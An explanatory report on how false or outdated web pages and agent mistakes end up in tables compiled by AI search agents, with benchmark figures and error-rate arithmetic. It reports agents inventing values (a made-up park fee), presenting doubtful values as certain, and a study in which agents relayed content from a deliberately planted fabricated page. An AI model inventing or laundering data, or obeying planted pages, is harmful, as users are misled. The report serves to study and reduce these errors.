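# How errors in web sources reach the tables that AI search agents compile, and the checks against them

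## How a search agent fills a table from the web

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, reads some of the results, decides what to look for next, and repeats this until it has an answer. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the process to three actions. The agent can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract from the page (the snippet). It can also fetch the page at one of those addresses, or stop and answer.

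People use search agents to find single obscure facts, to write long reports, and to collect many fairly easy facts into tables. An analyst might want a table of every company in a sector, with its revenue and head office. A person might find any one of those facts in a minute or two, but there are hundreds of them, spread over dozens of pages, and some of the pages are wrong. A wrong value copied from a page looks the same in the table as the correct values.

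*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a table-filling task as a pair $(Q, S)$, where $Q$ is the request in ordinary language and $S = \{C_1, \dots, C_m\}$ is the schema, or list of column headings. The request describes the entities but usually doesn't list them, so the agent first has to identify the complete set $E = \{e_1, \dots, e_n\}$. Then, for each entity $e_i$ and each column $C_j$, it has to find the cell value $T(i,j)$. The finished table has $n \times m$ cells.

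In one example, an applicant for a master's degree in civil engineering wants the minimum grade-point average (GPA) for admission at the Ivy League universities in the United States and the Group of Eight in Australia. The columns are country, university, alliance and minimum GPA. The request names the two alliances but no universities, so the agent has to find the members of each. Both have eight, so the table has 16 rows and 64 cells. Three of the four columns follow from the membership lists, but the GPA column needs a separate lookup for every university. A mistake about membership adds or removes a whole row, while a mistake in a GPA lookup affects one cell.

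The rest of this report uses an invented example. A purchasing manager wants a table of all the makers of industrial pumps in a region, with each firm's founding year, head office, latest annual revenue, number of employees and chief executive. There are 40 such firms, so with 5 attributes each, the table has 200 cells to fill. This count excludes the firms' names, which only label the rows.

A single agent could do all this in sequence, but slowly, and many systems divide the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the search and starts several sub-agents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. One of its example tasks, finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, is very much like filling a table. In *A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent finds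 the entities, hands out the lookups in batches, joins the resulting partial tables and checks the result against the schema. For the pump makers, the lead agent might compile the 40 names, give ten to each of four sub-agents, receive four partial tables of 50 cells and stack them. Checking against the schema will catch an empty cell or a missing column, but not a wrong year.

### One wrong year, from page to table

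Suppose that one of the 40 firms, Tarnwick Pumps, started in 1978, and that an online trade directory has 1987. The directory's editor copied the year from an old trade-fair catalogue, in which a typesetter had swapped two digits. This is what exists about Tarnwick's founding year at each stage:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Web page | "The firm probably dates from 1987." Last edit March 2011. A footnote credits a 2004 trade-fair catalogue. |
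| Search snippet | "The firm probably dates from 1987. It makes…", with the page's title and address |
| Sub-agent's notes | Founded 1987 (trade directory). Local news item from 2018 on the firm's 40th anniversary would make it 1978. |
| Partial table | 1987, with the directory's address beside it |
| Final table | 1987 |

The agent first loses the page's date and the footnote that explained where the year came from. In the scheme of Yu and colleagues, a search result has no date field, so the agent sees a date only if it appears in the title, address or extract. The agent could recover both the date and the footnote by opening the page, but failing to open it is common enough that Yu and colleagues list it as an error, "surface-level skimming". Even if the agent opens the page, it may not see the full text. In the set-up that Wong and colleagues use, the page-reading tool takes an address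 and a description of what the agent wants, and returns a summary of the relevant information. If the agent asks for a founding year, the summary will probably include it but may well leave out the footnote.

The sub-agent then drops the "probably" when it writes its notes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines a related problem in summaries of research papers, where a statement about, say, most of the patients in a trial becomes a statement about patients in general. A hedge on a date is slightly different from a quantifier, but the mechanism looks similar, because dropping the qualifying word makes the claim stronger.

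The notes still contain both years, but the partial table's column takes only one. The agent may have chosen 1987 because the directory states a founding year outright, while the anniversary report requires a subtraction. Yu and colleagues also list a habit of relying on whichever source appeared early or prominently, without resolving its conflict with other sources.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of handover in general terms. Before an agent commits to an output, it may have several candidates, some much better supported than others, but the output records only the one it chose. If a sub-agent chose 1987 by a narrow margin over 1978, the lead agent would receive a plain four-digit number, just as it would for a year that ten good pages confirm. The lead agent may later suspect the cell, for instance because it clashes with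 something else, but it must then estimate the risk afresh because the sub-agent's uncertainty was never passed on.

Last to go is the directory's address. The manager asked for five attributes, "source" was not among them, and the lead agent drops the extra column. Anthropic's engineers compare the relaying of everything through a lead agent to a game of telephone, and suggest that sub-agents save their output to files and pass back only a reference. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) puts most of the loss between successive agents down to summaries of summaries, and recommends writing each one from the original record. (That study is about rules that agents had worked out for themselves, so it applies to copied facts only by analogy.)

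The year itself, meanwhile, has come through all four handovers without a scratch.

### Source errors and agent errors

The value 1987 for Tarnwick is a source error, meaning a value that is false, outdated or biased on the web page itself and that the system copies faithfully. The term refers to where the false value came from, so it applies even though one could fairly blame the sub-agent for passing over the anniversary report.

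An agent error is a mistake the system itself makes by inventing, misreading, misplacing or omitting a value. Wong and colleagues give a clear example from the university task. The agent searched for Harvard's GPA requirement, received a snippet with a minimum of 3.0 out of 4.0, and entered that figure in Harvard's row. The snippet came from the University of Houston's civil engineering department, whose page contained no error.

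The distinction between source errors and extraction errors predates language-model agents. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) drew it at Google for programs that extract facts from web pages in bulk. Its worked example uses eight web pages to find Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give "USA", two wrongly give "Kenya" and two don't mention it. A program that extracts "Kenya" from one of the two false pages has passed on a source error, while one that extracts "Kenya" from a "USA" page has made an extraction error. A program can also misread a false page and extract "USA", which is correct only by accident.

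Dong and colleagues wanted to separate the two kinds of error because combining them makes good websites look unreliable. For someone commissioning a table, the opposite mistake, blaming the agent for every wrong cell, matters at least as much. The natural response would be to use an agent that reads more carefully, but it would still take 1987 from the trade directory, because that is the year the directory gives.

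Readers need a cell's provenance, the record of the page and passage it came from, to tell which kind of error it contains. *DataRecycle* (2026), a system that builds tables from scattered web pages, shows provenance in a panel beside the table. When the user selects a cell, the panel shows a card for each source with its address, the type of site (such as a news outlet or a government report), the exact words on the page, and tags for the entity, attribute, time and unit that the system extracted. The user can open the original page or exclude a bad source.

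With a panel like that, a reader would find the Harvard mistake in seconds, because the address is Houston's. A cell has citation support if the cited page contains its value for the same entity and attribute. The Harvard cell lacks that support. Tarnwick's 1987 has it, and anyone who clicks through will find 1987 on the page, along with the "probably" that the table left out. Checking for citation support can expose many agent errors, but it doesn't show that the page is right.

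When grading an agent's work, it is easy to confuse whether a claim matches its source with whether it is true. Anthropic's grading rubric sensibly scores citation accuracy separately from source quality, which covers the use of primary sources over weaker secondary ones. But it scores "factual accuracy" by whether claims match their sources, so a faithful copy of a false founding year would pass.

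### Random errors and bias

The swapped digits in the catalogue were an accident and affect one firm. An accident on another page could just as easily make a firm look too old as too young, whereas a bias shifts many cells in the same direction.

The University of Florida's *Founding dates for firms going public in the U.S. during 1975-2025* (2026) lists many firms that started before 1900 with a founding year of 1900 or 1901. In the notes, its compilers ask users to treat those years as "no later than". Anyone who copies them as exact years will introduce errors that always make the firm too young. In 2020 and 2022, the compilers also changed about 130 founding years to earlier ones after looking into discrepancies with another database.

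Founding years are prone to this kind of error because "founded" has several reasonable meanings. The notes from the University of Florida describe an imaginary firm that began as a partnership in 1965, incorporated in 1967, reincorporated in Delaware in 1974, and merged in 1982 with a company dating from 1957. The compilers would choose 1965, or 1957 if the merged firm had taken both names. A website that used the year of the latest registration would list 1974, and would also give too late a year for every other firm with a similar history.

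Suppose 12 of the 40 founding years in the pump table are wrong by ten years each. If six are too early and six too late, the errors cancel and the sector's average founding year doesn't change. If all 12 are too late, the average is $12 \times 10 / 40 = 3$ years too late, and the sector looks younger than it is.

How much of a table one page's bias can affect depends on where the values come from. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a set of Korean table-filling tasks, has 27 tables whose entire content sits on a single page and 201 with at least one attribute that the agent must look up elsewhere, row by row. In an election table, for example, the winners and their parties come from the results page, but each winner's age has to come from a biography, so errors on the results page can't affect the ages. In a single-page table, the page's bias can affect every column. It can also affect a whole column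 in other tables if all of that column's values come from one page. For example, if a table takes the founding dates of 40 pump makers from one directory, any habit its editors had in dating firms can affect all 40 cells.

### Why a table hides doubt

In prose, an agent could write that Tarnwick probably dates from 1987, although a newspaper report of its fortieth anniversary points to 1978. A founding-year column has room only for the year. When people scan, sort or average that column, a doubtful 1987 counts the same as a certain one.

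Shi and colleagues call the result "confidence laundering", meaning that a shaky decision gets more trust than it deserves because it arrives in a well-formed package. They write that a structured field "appears validated", and they make the same complaint about fluent text. But a table has no room for the "probably" that a writer can add to any sentence, unless somebody planned a place for it. Tables that people compile have this problem too. According to the University of Florida notes, many founding dates for spin-offs "are guesses", but the years are in a separate spreadsheet, which a person or an agent can download without opening the notes.

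Shi and colleagues consider a column of confidence scores only a partial solution, because a single number can mark a value as risky without showing why. A score of 0.6 might reflect an old page, a vague definition or two conflicting years, and these problems need different fixes. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which might help the next agent but would be unintelligible to a purchasing manager.

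*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test for research agents, lists the sources for each cell in its reference answers and records whether each retrieved page supports the answer. Another field classes the sources as consistent, divergent or single, and a note gives the cause of any divergence. Tarnwick's cell would be classed as divergent, with both the directory's 1987 and the newspaper's implied 1978 recorded.

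An agent can fill a cell with a precise value or a range, or it can abstain, which means marking the cell "not available" or "disputed". Wong and colleagues explicitly allow abstention in some of their tasks, telling the agent to write "NA" for missing data or "no minimum GPA specified" where a university doesn't state one. In a task of theirs about entrance fees at US national parks for June 2025, the agent should have abstained when its search found nothing for that date, but it entered an invented fee of $15 for the Everglades.

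For Tarnwick, "disputed: 1978 or 1987" would be more useful to the purchasing manager than 1987 with no sign of doubt. But abstaining leaves work for the manager, who would still have 60 lookups to do if the agent marked 60 of the 200 cells "not available".

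## Setting the accuracy a table needs

An agent that gets 98% of its cells right will make 4 errors on average in the 200-cell pump table, and the purchasing manager can't tell which cells are wrong. The harm these errors do depends a good deal on whether they occur one at a time or all together.

### Scattered and clustered errors

Suppose that each cell has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. All five attributes in a row are then right with probability $0.98^5$, or 90.4%, so about 36 of the 40 firms have no errors in their row. The whole table is right with probability $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%. Roughly four tables in five will have between two and six wrong cells.

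The chance of a perfect table falls much faster than the share of correct cells:

| Chance that a cell is wrong | Wrong cells on average | A given row fully right | Whole table right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 77.4% | 0.004% |
| 2% | 4 | 90.4% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2 | 95.1% | 13.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 99.5% | 81.9% |

For an even chance of a perfect table, the error rate has to be below 0.35%, or about one cell in 290.

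Treating the cells as independent is reasonable for swapped digits and similar accidents on 200 separate pages. But agents often take a whole column from one list. Suppose instead that each of the five columns comes from its own page, such as a directory for the founding years and a ranking for the revenues, and that each page has a 2% chance of being wrong throughout.

On average, $5 \times 0.02 \times 40 = 4$ cells are still wrong. But the table now has no errors 90.4% of the time, because only five pages can go wrong instead of 200 separate cells. In 9.2% of cases exactly one page is bad, which makes 40 cells wrong, and in 0.4% two or more pages are bad. A page with every value wrong is an extreme case, but a revenue list in the wrong currency would be an example.

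Any given row has the same 90.4% chance of being right under both assumptions, so the average share of correct cells or correct rows across a thousand tables of each kind would show no difference between them. The share of perfect tables, however, would differ by a factor of about fifty. The manager is commissioning only one table. If the errors are clustered, that table will most likely be perfect, but there is about a one in ten chance that every row will contain a wrong value.

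### Item F1, row F1 and success rate

Benchmarks for table-filling agents compare the agent's table with a reference table that people (or another system) have compiled and checked. Two quantities matter. Precision is the share of what the agent returned that is correct, and recall is the share of the reference that the agent correctly returned. The F1 score combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

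which stays close to the lower of the two. Item F1 applies this to single cells, and row F1 applies it to rows, where a row counts as correct only if all its cells are. The success rate is the share of tables that match the reference completely, with no row missing and none added.

*WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that resells access to language models, includes a small real example. An agent had to list the abortion clinics within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The reference table has six clinics and 30 cells, counting the names. The agent found three clinics and got the Saturday hours wrong for one.

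The table's precision over cells was therefore 14/15, or 93.3%, and its recall was 14/30, or 46.7%, which gives an item F1 of 62.2. Two of its three rows were fully correct, and the reference had six rows, so its row F1 was 44.4. The table as a whole failed. A reader would have seen 14 correct cells out of 15 and nothing to indicate that three clinics were missing.

### What agents score on WideSearch

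To build WideSearch, Wong and colleagues turned real users' queries into 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, on 18 topics. They discarded any task that a model could answer from memory, and any that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. The English reference tables average 939 cells and the Chinese ones 2,001. An agent that got one cell in a thousand wrong, at random, would complete a 939-cell table without error only 39% of the time.

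In 2025, the best success rate among the agents was 5.1%, achieved by OpenAI's o3 working as a lead agent with sub-agents. Claude Sonnet 4, in the same arrangement, had a higher item F1 but a lower success rate. Wong and colleagues give the best rate as 7% in the abstract of their 2026 conference version.

For o3, precision over cells averaged 67.2% and recall 54.5%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that for every 100 cells in the reference, the agent returned about 81, of which 54 or 55 were right and the rest wrong or superfluous. The agent both omitted cells and got cells wrong, and on these numbers the wrong cells outnumbered the omitted ones.

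Wong and colleagues also gave one model, Kimi K2, up to 128 attempts at each task and kept the best. Its item F1 rose to nearly 80, but it still completed fewer than 20% of the tables. They conclude that these agents can find any one fact without much difficulty but struggle to get every fact in a table right.

Those results are now out of date. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the February report on a later model in the same family, gives an item F1 of 72.8 for a single agent and 79.0 for a team of agents working in parallel. The highest scores on OpenRouter's leaderboard, in its snapshot of 21 November 2026, are higher again:

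| Model | Year | Item F1 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, with sub-agents | 2025 | 57.3 | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with sub-agents | 2025 | 62.2 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 68.2 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 83.4 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 84.0 | 21.0% |

The 2026 rows aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 ones. The two GPT-5.6 runs cover 100 of the 200 tasks. The models read only the extracts in the search results and didn't open any pages, which should lower the scores. But the questions have been public for over a year, so a model may have memorised some answers.

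The set-up around the model also affects accuracy. With the same limit of 25 search turns, GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 77.4 to 84.0 depending on the search engine. With the best engine, cutting the limit to one turn lowered the share of tables it completed from 21% to 13%. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna access to full pages and measured item F1 scores from 66.0 to 78.2 across four interfaces between the model and the web. Those scores are lower than Luna's 83.4 on the leaderboard, but the search engine and the model's reasoning setting also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that reading whole pages lowers accuracy.

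The 2026 scores also show that errors are heavily clustered. All but two of the 200 tasks have more than 100 cells. If 16% of cells were wrong at random, an agent would get a 100-cell table perfect about once in 37 million attempts, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got 21% of its tables perfect. It must be getting some tables entirely right and others badly wrong. The same goes for Claude Opus 5, which is 16 points behind on item F1 but completes almost as many tables. Part of that gap may come from the scoring rule that an empty or unreadable table gets zero. At an item F1 of 84, a 200-cell table may therefore have no wrong cells or a hundred, rather than the 32 the manager might expect from the score.

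Some of the failures may also be grading errors. A language model grades the cells that need judgement, such as differently worded names, and Wong and colleagues found that their automatic grading agreed with human graders 98.0% of the time. That is good agreement for item F1 but less adequate for the success rate, because a grader that wrongly rejected 1% of correct cells at random would pass a fully correct 200-cell table only 13.4% of the time.

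### Right rows, wrong cells

*Ko-WideSearch*, from June 2026, tested 20 agents on 228 Korean tables. GPT-5.5 found nearly all the right entities (item F1 of 92.8), got about three quarters of their attributes right (a score of 74.3), and got about half the rows fully correct (row F1 of 53.7). It completed 19.3% of the tables. The item F1 isn't comparable with the WideSearch scores above, because here it counts only the entries that identify each row, such as the names of the airlines in a table of airlines.

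The best agents all had this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 found essentially the right set of rows on 82% of the tables, but on 66% of all tables at least one cell in those rows was wrong, leaving 16% fully correct. For the pump table, this suggests that the manager should worry more about the details given for each firm than about the list of 40 firms. The list may still need attention, though, because "makers of industrial pumps in a region" is a looser category than membership of a sports league or the candidates in an election.

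Longer tables weren't noticeably harder. Row F1 was 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows and 35.0 for those of more than 30. Wider tables were harder. GPT-5.5's row F1 fell from 58.9 on the easiest tier, with a median of three columns, to 48.1 on the hardest, with a median of seven. The hardest tier also differs in that two entries together identify each row, such as a province and an election. Both results are roughly what one would expect, since an extra column gives every row one more chance to fail and an extra row doesn't affect the others. A manager who doesn't need the number of employees can get more rows that are fully correct by leaving that column out.

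In a re-run with three of the models, free-text cells scored worst, at 49, followed by choices from a fixed list at 51, numbers at 55, names at 56 and dates at 58. Free text has no standard form, so the agent has to find the relevant passage and put it in its own words. Most of the errors were real rather than differences in wording, since row F1 rose by only 0.8 to 4.9 points when a language model gave credit for answers that meant the same thing. The spread between column types is fairly small, though, and even for dates, the best type, the three models were far below the 98% in the example.

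GPT-5.5 also did much better on tables whose entire content is on one page, with a row F1 of 75.1 compared with 50.8 for the rest. Some of the difference is because all the single-page tables are in the easiest tier. A single list page makes the agent's work easier, but it also creates the clustered case.

### How much of this comes from false pages

None of these scores separates source errors from agent errors, and the benchmarks' design excludes many source errors. Wong and colleagues admit only questions whose answers are stable over time, don't depend on region or ideology, and can be checked objectively. These rules make grading fair, but they leave out many of the errors found on web pages, such as a company profile that still lists last year's revenue or a chief executive who has left.

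*Ko-WideSearch* goes further. During construction, a separate pass looks up every attribute again and drops a column as "source-fragile" if its values don't agree with this second source, as can happen with volatile rankings and ambiguous role labels. A column of founding years like Tarnwick's would probably be dropped too. The measured error rates therefore come from columns on which web sources mostly agree, and the manager's own columns may well have higher error rates.

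Another problem, which no filter of this kind can solve, is that the reference tables come from the web too. If every available page repeats the same false year, the reference will contain it, and an agent that copies it will score a point.

*VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) tested agents on 302 long research tasks and had GPT-5 sort the failures into four types. For OpenAI's Deep Research agent with o3, 63% of the labels were "misinformation". The paper uses this term for errors the agents make themselves, not for false information on web pages. According to the paper, these agents often find relevant evidence but "hallucinate or approximate key numerical or factual details". In its example, the agent classed Andy Warhol's *Shot Sage Blue Marilyn*, a silkscreen, as an oil painting.

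The researchers interpret these as mostly agent errors. But a false value that an agent copied faithfully would presumably get the same label, so the 63% can't be divided into agent errors and source errors. The 2% in the arithmetic above is also an assumption. It would be rash to infer a rate of source errors from any of these benchmarks.

### When the missing rows change the answer

A table can support a false conclusion even if every value in it is correct. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, describes agents collecting genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. The researchers wrote 120 requests covering 40 pathogens and determined by hand how many sequences each should return.

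One request asked for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014, with limits on length and quality. The right number was 266. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same prompt three times, returned 106, then 15, then 5. (It is an older model. Anthropic restricts newer ones for this kind of work on biosafety grounds.)

The researchers then used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. The method arranges the sequences in a family tree according to their mutations and works back to the date of their most recent common ancestor. The sequences the researchers had collected by hand gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. The agent's 106 sequences gave April 2014, and one of the two smaller sets gave 1922.

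Nobody would believe 1922, so that error is fairly harmless. April 2014 is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. The set of 106 had no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started. That gap probably matters more than the set's size, because the estimate might have moved much less if the agent had lost the same number at random from every country. The database did contain the missing sequences, so the agent made the error by omitting them. But a reader who checked each of the 106 against the database might have found nothing wrong.

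Across all the requests, the six systems' mean accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. Luebbert says accuracy must be "effectively 100%", because one missing record can determine whether a diagnostic test seems to cover the circulating strains. The researchers wrote a program, gget virus, to do the retrieval for the agents. It applies the filters and collects all pages of results in the same way every time. With it, every agent scored above 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%.

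A purchasing manager can use only part of this, since no single database lists pump makers with their revenues and chief executives. A trade register might supply the list of firms, and a complete list matters most if the manager wants a total. If the largest firm has 30% of the sector's revenue and its row is missing, the total is 30% too low, even if the other 39 revenues are exact.

### A tolerance for each column

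Virologists and purchasing managers need different levels of accuracy, and so do the columns of one table. One way to set them is to ask what a wrong value would cost. If a wrong value in a column costs $c$ hours of work on average, and there are $n$ rows, then an error rate of $p$ costs $n \times p \times c$ hours. A manager who can accept a loss of $L$ hours on that column can tolerate an error rate of up to

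$$p = \frac{L}{n \times c}$$

With 40 firms and an acceptable loss of four hours per column, some invented but plausible costs give these limits:

| Column | What the manager uses it for | Cost of a wrong value | Tolerable error rate | Wrong cells allowed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Excluding firms too small for the contract | 40 hours | 0.25% | 0.1 |
| Head office | Planning visits | 5 hours | 2% | 0.8 |
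| Employees | Rough idea of size | 2 hours | 5% | 2 |
| Chief executive | Addressing a letter | 1 hour | 10% | 4 |
| Founding year | Background | 15 minutes | 40% | 16 |

Since the tolerable error rate for founding years is 40%, the manager might reasonably ask whether they are worth collecting at all. The limit for revenue is 0.25%, far lower than any error rate in the benchmarks above, so the manager shouldn't take that column from an agent unchecked.

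It may help to tolerate errors that don't affect the decision. If the contract needs a supplier with at least 10 million in revenue, listing 75 million for a firm with 80 million does no harm, but listing 9 million for a firm with 11 million would wrongly rule it out. Benchmarks make similar allowances. Wong and colleagues accept small differences in some numbers, and *Ko-WideSearch* accepts a bare year as a match for a full date in the same year. The manager can choose a margin that suits the decision, so that only firms near the threshold need a precise figure.

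The formula treats the cost of 40 wrong cells as 40 times the cost of one. That is about right when each wrong cell means a letter to the wrong chief executive, but not when the manager will add up or rank a column. In a total or an average, scattered errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction don't. In a ranking, the order of the firms doesn't change if one page overstates all the revenues by 10%, but scattered errors of 10% can change it. The manager should therefore mainly limit the chance that a whole page is wrong if the column will be totalled or averaged, and the number of separate mistakes if it will be ranked.

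The tolerances should also treat a blank differently from a wrong value, which benchmark scores generally don't do. In a grading example from Wong and colleagues, where the reference is 200k, a missing answer and a wrong answer of 128k both get 0. An agent tuned to such a score gains nothing by leaving a cell blank, since a guess might earn a point. But if the manager needs half an hour to look up a missing revenue and loses 40 hours to a wrong one, a blank is better when the chance of error exceeds $0.5/40$, or 1.25%. A wrong name for the chief executive takes only an hour of the manager's time, so the agent should guess unless the guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

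## Choosing which web sources to use

An agent looking up a fact about Tarnwick has to choose from the pages that a search engine returns, often about ten at a time. They may be of very different kinds:

| Kind of page | What it might hold on Tarnwick | How its value can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Primary record | Accounts filed with the company register | Covers an earlier year, or only part of the business |
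| News report | Interview with the founder in a local paper | Rounded, or taken from a press release |
| Aggregator | Directory entry compiled from other sites | Copying mistakes, with no sign of where the value came from |
| Outdated copy | An old version of the firm's own page, still online | True only when somebody wrote it |
| Content farm | "Top 20 pump makers", written to attract search traffic | Nobody checked it |
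| User post | Forum comment by a former employee | Faulty memory, or a grudge |
| AI-written page | Company profile from a language model | Invented details, or mistakes from the pages the model used |

These kinds of sources overlap, since a content farm may well publish AI-written versions of an aggregator's entries. People can also deliberately add false values to pages that anyone can edit.

The mix of source types an agent gets depends on the subject. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites, 33% went to government sites, 15% to Wikipedia, 15% to academic sites, and 9% to Reddit and other social media. News outlets hardly appeared among these sites. But the 25 sites received less than a quarter of all citations. The rest went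 to thousands of other sites, most of which the engines cited only once.

In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), over 75% of the sources that ChatGPT cited came from established institutions, a group that includes news outlets and Wikipedia. Probably no institution comparable to a national health agency publishes a reliable page on every industrial pump firm, so an agent compiling a table of these firms would have to take many of its values from obscure sites.

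### Content farms

A content farm is a site that publishes large numbers of shallow articles to rank well in search results. To estimate how common these sites are, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, had GPT-4.1 write a question that the user in each of 1,000 fictional profiles might ask, then collected up to ten Google results per question. GPT-4.1 flagged 380 of the 8,933 resulting websites (4.3%) as probable content farms.

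That is 0.38 per search, so if pump makers were a typical subject, 200 lookups of one search each would bring in about 76 such pages. The researchers say their use of GPT-4.1 as a judge is tentative. GPT-4.1 judged pages mostly on shallow text, missing sources and heavy advertising, and a page with all three faults can still have the right founding year.

The researchers also tested whether search results change a model's answers. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, and Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, answered them with and without Google search. Search changed 46 of the answers. The researchers read these and found that most had moved towards accepting a risky treatment, often after the model had retrieved a source such as an anecdotal blog post.

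Some of the 46 might have changed on a second run even without search. The direction of the changes doesn't rule this out, because when a model usually rejects risky treatments, most of the answers that can change are rejections.

A controlled test by Dong, Guo and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They wrote 300 harmless questions and added one fabricated page to the genuine search results for each. They counted how often the agent passed on the fabricated content, such as a false claim, a product recommendation or dangerous advice. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 90.5% of trials when it received the results of one search, and in 57.4% when it could plan several rounds of searching. Reasoning models generally did so less often.

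These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers kept only test cases in which the fabricated page had already misled a small model. Still, they show that an agent can follow a fabricated page even when it also has several good ones.

### AI-written pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated how many of the cited pages were written by a language model. The answers to their questions, which were all in English and relevant to the United States, cited 26,266 different pages. They extracted the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 3,056 of those pages, or 16%, with shares ranging from 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% of Copilot's.

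The researchers first tested the detector, Pangram, on texts whose origin they knew. It cleared all 200 that people had written before 2022 and caught all 200 that the researchers had just generated. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-written material, so the 16% figure for cited pages is probably too low. If Pangram missed the same share of the cited pages and raised no false alarms, the true figure would be about 23%. False alarms are unlikely to matter much. A test on 200 texts could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 1%, but that rate would explain fewer than 200 of the 3,056 flagged pages.

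The audit didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate, and many may be. Such pages are hard to recognise. The researchers checked 200 of them for a statement that AI had helped write the page, and found none. Blocking the sites with the most flagged pages wouldn't help much either, because the top 35 sites had only a quarter of the total. Those 35 include Reddit and PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, and few people would want to block either outright.

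The year 1987 in an AI-written profile of Tarnwick might also have come from the trade directory. If so, the profile would look like a second source but would only be repeating the directory.

### Thin coverage and bias

Even if every page is written honestly, a column can be skewed because the web covers some firms better than others. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured a gap of this kind between languages. Over two weeks in February 2026, they tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day articles from six regional BBC services. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for the English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish services, but 79.3% for Hindi, the language in which every chatbot did worst.

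Part of the gap comes from the choice of stories, since the BBC's Hindi service carries more local news, which is harder for chatbots in any language. But the chatbots still did worse in Hindi when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. They could read and write Hindi well enough, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page instead. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, although it had only 3.1% of the citations.

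One question was about the share of the world's merchant seafarers who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot used English-language maritime reports, which gave 10–12%. Its answer counts as an error under the scoring because the question was about the article's figure. The English-language figure may be correct for a different year or definition.

In other cases the page had the right topic but the wrong scope, such as crude oil imports instead of all imports. The same could easily happen with the pump makers. If a firm's accounts are in the local language and the English pages give only its parent group's revenue, an agent may enter the group's figure. If it does this for ten firms that each have a revenue of 8 million and belong to a group with a revenue of 30 million, the column's total will be 220 million too high. These errors don't cancel out, because a group's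 revenue is nearly always larger than that of one member.

Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had failed to find enough relevant material, and in 32.7% it had used a relevant page with different details. The failures to find anything were concentrated on local events and on people and organisations with little coverage elsewhere. Searches for a family-owned pump maker in a small town are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps more often, since search engines index the BBC unusually well.

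Publishers also restrict what agents can read. The BBC uses a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' programs to stay off its site, and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore it. Although all the questions came from BBC articles, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, while Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC. Suzgun and colleagues think the difference is at least partly due to how far each company complies with such restrictions. Two agents with identical instructions may therefore fill the same column from different sources, and an agent can't follow an instruction to use a preferred site if it can't open that site.

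### Lists of allowed sites

The strictest way to control sources is to give the agent a list of sites and let it read nothing else. For revenue, the manager might allow only the company register and the stock exchange. If those two sources have figures for 12 of the 40 firms, the other 28 cells stay blank, and looking them up takes the manager 14 hours at half an hour each.

Because a wrong revenue figure does the manager much more harm than a blank, the strict list is still the better choice unless other sites are right almost 99% of the time.

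But the blanks won't be spread evenly, because the firms that publish full accounts are likely to be the large ones. If the 12 firms have an average revenue of 60 million and the other 28 an average of 8 million, the true average for the sector is 23.6 million. Anyone who averages only the filled cells will get 60 million, about two and a half times the true figure, even though every value in the column is correct. The manager can avoid this by looking up the blanks before calculating the average, or by reporting it as the average of the 12 firms only.

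A looser approach is to block sites with a poor reputation and allow the rest. Existing ratings cover only a small part of the web. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover about 8,000 sites, and added categories for others, such as government and research sites. Its credibility scores excluded any site without a rating. That is reasonable when measuring chatbots, but an agent has to decide whether to read an unrated page. Allaham and Diakopoulos's 712 questions led to 7,675 sites, and a directory of pump makers is unlikely to have a rating. Blocking all unrated sites will leave many cells blank, but allowing them gives the agent little protection where it most needs it.

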